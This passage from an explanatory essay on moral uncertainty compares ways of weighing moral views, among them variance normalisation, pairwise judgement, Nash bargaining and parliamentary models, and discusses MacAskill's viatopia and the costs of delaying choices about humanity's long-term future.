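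The equal variance method takes all the outcomes into account. It rescales the views so that their scores have the same variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend it as the best way to give views "equal say", and show that it follows from two different precise definitions of that idea.

To calculate a spread, we have to assign each outcome a probability, and in the example those probabilities decide which option is chosen. Nearly all the spread on the ceiling-only view comes from dystopia. If dystopia is rare, the spread is smaller, so scaling that view to match the others makes a dystopia count for more. Under Forethought's assumptions, the cautious option wins narrowly, but if the four outcomes are equally likely, the ambitious option wins.

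One can also question the aim of equal say, since theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. More may be at stake on some views than on others. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarian view that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures. It is natural to assume that human lives are worth the same on both. Suppose that 100 humans are worth 100 points on both views and that 800 animals would add 400 points on the second. If these are the largest amounts available, the worst-to-best scale makes 100 humans worth 100 points on the first view but only 20 on the second. Someone who came to believe that animals matter would therefore have to lower their estimate of how much humans matter.

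Pairwise judgement begins with what two views share. Forethought applies it in two steps:

1. The unlimited and ceiling-only views both count bads without limit, so they presumably agree on how bad the worst feasible future is. Multiplying the unlimited view's scores by 10,000 achieves this.
2. The two views with a ceiling disagree only about bads, so they presumably agree on how good the best feasible future is. Their scores already match there.

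The ambitious option is then much better, because the best feasible future is worth 10,000 on the unlimited view. The paper supports this scale by pointing out that the three views nearly agree about a future of modest size, since common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the unlimited view and 0.8 on the other two. But the scale also gives the unlimited view most of the influence. About 8% credence in that view is enough to make the ambitious option better, if the remaining credence is split equally between the other two.

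Pairwise judgement also helps with the conservative view. Cohen gave existing things extra value but did not change the ordinary value of new things. This suggests that simple weighing and conservatism agree about gains, so we should multiply only the losses, which gives an average of −0.34.

Other pairs of views have no obvious point of agreement. The total and average views both value a single happy person, so we might set their stakes equal in a world of one person. In a world of billions, the stakes would then be billions of times higher on the total view. If we instead set them equal in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view would dominate almost every real decision.

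Forethought draws only tentative conclusions. It considers equal variance and pairwise judgement the most plausible scales. On both scales, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger under the unlimited view than under the other two views. The unlimited view therefore tends to have the most influence on choices between options that are all better than extinction.

### Acting on the most credible view

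Someone who distrusts all four scales could follow the moral view they find most credible. This requires no comparison between views, but the result depends on how we count them. Suppose a person has 40% credence in the unlimited view and 30% in each of the other two. They would choose the ambitious option, even though they think there is a 60% chance that the cautious one is better. If we counted the other two as versions of a single view with a ceiling, that view would have 60% credence and they would choose the cautious option.

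Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman suggest counting two theories as one only if the person is certain they will never face a choice on which the theories differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this would split most moral outlooks into a great many theories. A person might have 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different theories that give priority to the worse off, and would then have to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 others opposed it.

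Choosing the option most likely to be best avoids the counting problem but ignores how much is at stake. In the 40–30–30 case, that option is the cautious one. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who has three ways to use a medicine and is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One choice is right if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and another is the reverse. The third is slightly wrong either way, so Susan can be certain it isn't the best choice, but it still seems the sensible one. The future that keeps craft could similarly be a sensible choice for people who can't decide between two more extreme futures.

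### Bargaining between views

Susan's third choice is a compromise, and bargaining theory gives a way to find compromises without a shared unit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat each moral view as a party to a negotiation. They use a solution devised by the mathematician John Nash, which picks the option with the highest value of

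(V₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (V₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (Vₙ − dₙ)^pₙ.

Here dᵢ is the value, on view i, of what would happen if the parties failed to agree. Multiplying one view's scores by ten multiplies this product by the same factor for every option, so the ranking stays the same.

But somebody has to decide what happens without agreement, and there is no real negotiation to settle it. If we allow lotteries between the cautious and ambitious options and give the three views equal credence, the answer depends on this choice:

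- If failure to agree would mean extinction, the cautious option wins. The ambitious option is worse than extinction on the ceiling-only view, so its representative would refuse it.
- If failure would mean the worst feasible future, the ambitious option wins.
- If each view's starting point is whichever of the two options is worse on that view, the solution is a lottery with a one-third chance of the ambitious option.

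So the method replaces an arbitrary unit with a starting point that is just as hard to justify.

Bargaining can also give different answers depending on whether we make decisions together or one at a time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is torn between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. On the utilitarian view, much more is at stake in the donation, while on the common-sense view, much more is at stake in the killing. If she bargains over each decision separately, she should toss a fair coin for each, which gives her a one in four chance of killing someone and helping the homeless, a bad result on both views. If she makes the decisions together, she can let the two die and spend the money on reducing extinction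 risk, which is nearly the best combination on both views.

In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than averaging on at least one kind of shared scale. In the published *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they say the question is open.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a more definite starting point. Each view's representative gets a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that view, and may spend it alone or make deals with the others. Suppose Jane has equal credence in the view that creating happy people is good and the view that creating anyone is wrong. Without a deal, the first view's representative would fund fertility treatment and the second's would fund contraception, and their efforts would cancel out. Both think funding malaria nets is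 better than achieving nothing, so they should agree to spend everything on nets.

This works well for futures that people can divide. For example, Forethought suggests that people who would be content with common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way and total utilitarians could use every other accessible galaxy, which would give both groups nearly everything they want. But two groups that each want as much as possible of different things would gain much less from a deal. Real groups can also make threats. For example, a group could threaten to mistreat animals unless people who care about those animals give it resources.

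However, nobody can divide a single gamble on the fate of civilisation. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament whose delegates represent moral views in proportion to a person's credence in them. They favour a voting rule that gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. If nobody compromised, the ambitious option would have a one-third chance of winning. The ceiling-only delegates would dread that result and have good reason to offer the unlimited view's delegates a compromise, such as a safer plan for settling more of the universe.

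### Keeping options open

When the choice can wait, people could first try to reduce their uncertainty. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for a halfway stage, a society that is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares it to a teenager getting a good education before deciding what to do in life, and to lost travellers climbing to higher ground. One version is the long reflection, an earlier idea of his and Toby Ord's, in which a society safe from catastrophe takes time to work out what the best future would be.

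MacAskill has the development of superintelligent AI in mind when he offers viatopia as an alternative to two approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but the ideals of one generation often look terrible to later generations. Others would solve the most urgent problems one at a time, an approach the writer Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once.

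His provisional list of what a viatopia needs begins with things useful for almost any aim, including wealth, scientific knowledge, peaceful coordination and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well: keeping many different futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and letting better arguments win over time.

The three-good example shows how much keeping an option open can be worth. Suppose a society thinks that present and future weights are equally likely to be right, that a point is worth the same under both, and that craft can't be revived once it has gone. Both futures then have an expected score of 15. If the society keeps craft until it learns which weights are right, it can then stay as it is if they are the present weights, scoring 15.5, or drop craft if they are the future weights, scoring 18. The average is 16.75,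 so keeping craft adds an expected 1.75 points a year from then on, and waiting doesn't lower the expected score in the meantime.

Waiting can involve a loss. If the society spent that time in the present, it would score 11.75 a year instead of 15, and it would need nearly two years of the later benefit to make up for each year of waiting. The calculation also assumes that people will discover which weights are right, but their values might just drift.

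### Whom waiting favours

Delay and reflection favour some values over others, partly because patient people save more. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year. One group reinvests all of it, and the other spends enough that its wealth grows by only 2% a year. After a century, the patient group owns about 95% of the total. Forethought notes that patience may favour altruists, who have reason to save for the sake of future people, but it equally favours patient people with mistaken or selfish aims. A long delay is also a serious loss on a view that gives special weight to people alive today, because many of them would die before it ended.

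People also have to decide how to reflect, including whether to trust their first intuitions or prefer simple theories, and whether to accept conclusions far from where they started. Forethought compares people who reflect in different ways to two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Some people, including some religious believers, would only accept reflection that kept certain beliefs fixed, so a society that required everyone to keep an open mind would be taking sides against them.

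The supposedly all-purpose goods on MacAskill's list aren't neutral either. On some conservative and religious views, technological progress destroys traditional ways of life, so a society that accumulated technology while it deliberated would lose what their adherents value most. Forethought also warns that a society too anxious about moral error could become meddling and overcautious, and stifle the freedom it needs to improve.

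Choosing immediately isn't neutral either, since it would favour the values of whoever has power now. But people should consider who gains from a delay before agreeing to one. Delay can also rule out a bargain that would have satisfied everyone. People who are not yet rich might happily give up any claim to distant galaxies in return for a comfortable life, but once they have that life, they may want the galaxies as well.

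A society could avoid some of these effects by agreeing on each group's share of future resources before the reflection begins, but then the people who had reflected least would set the shares.
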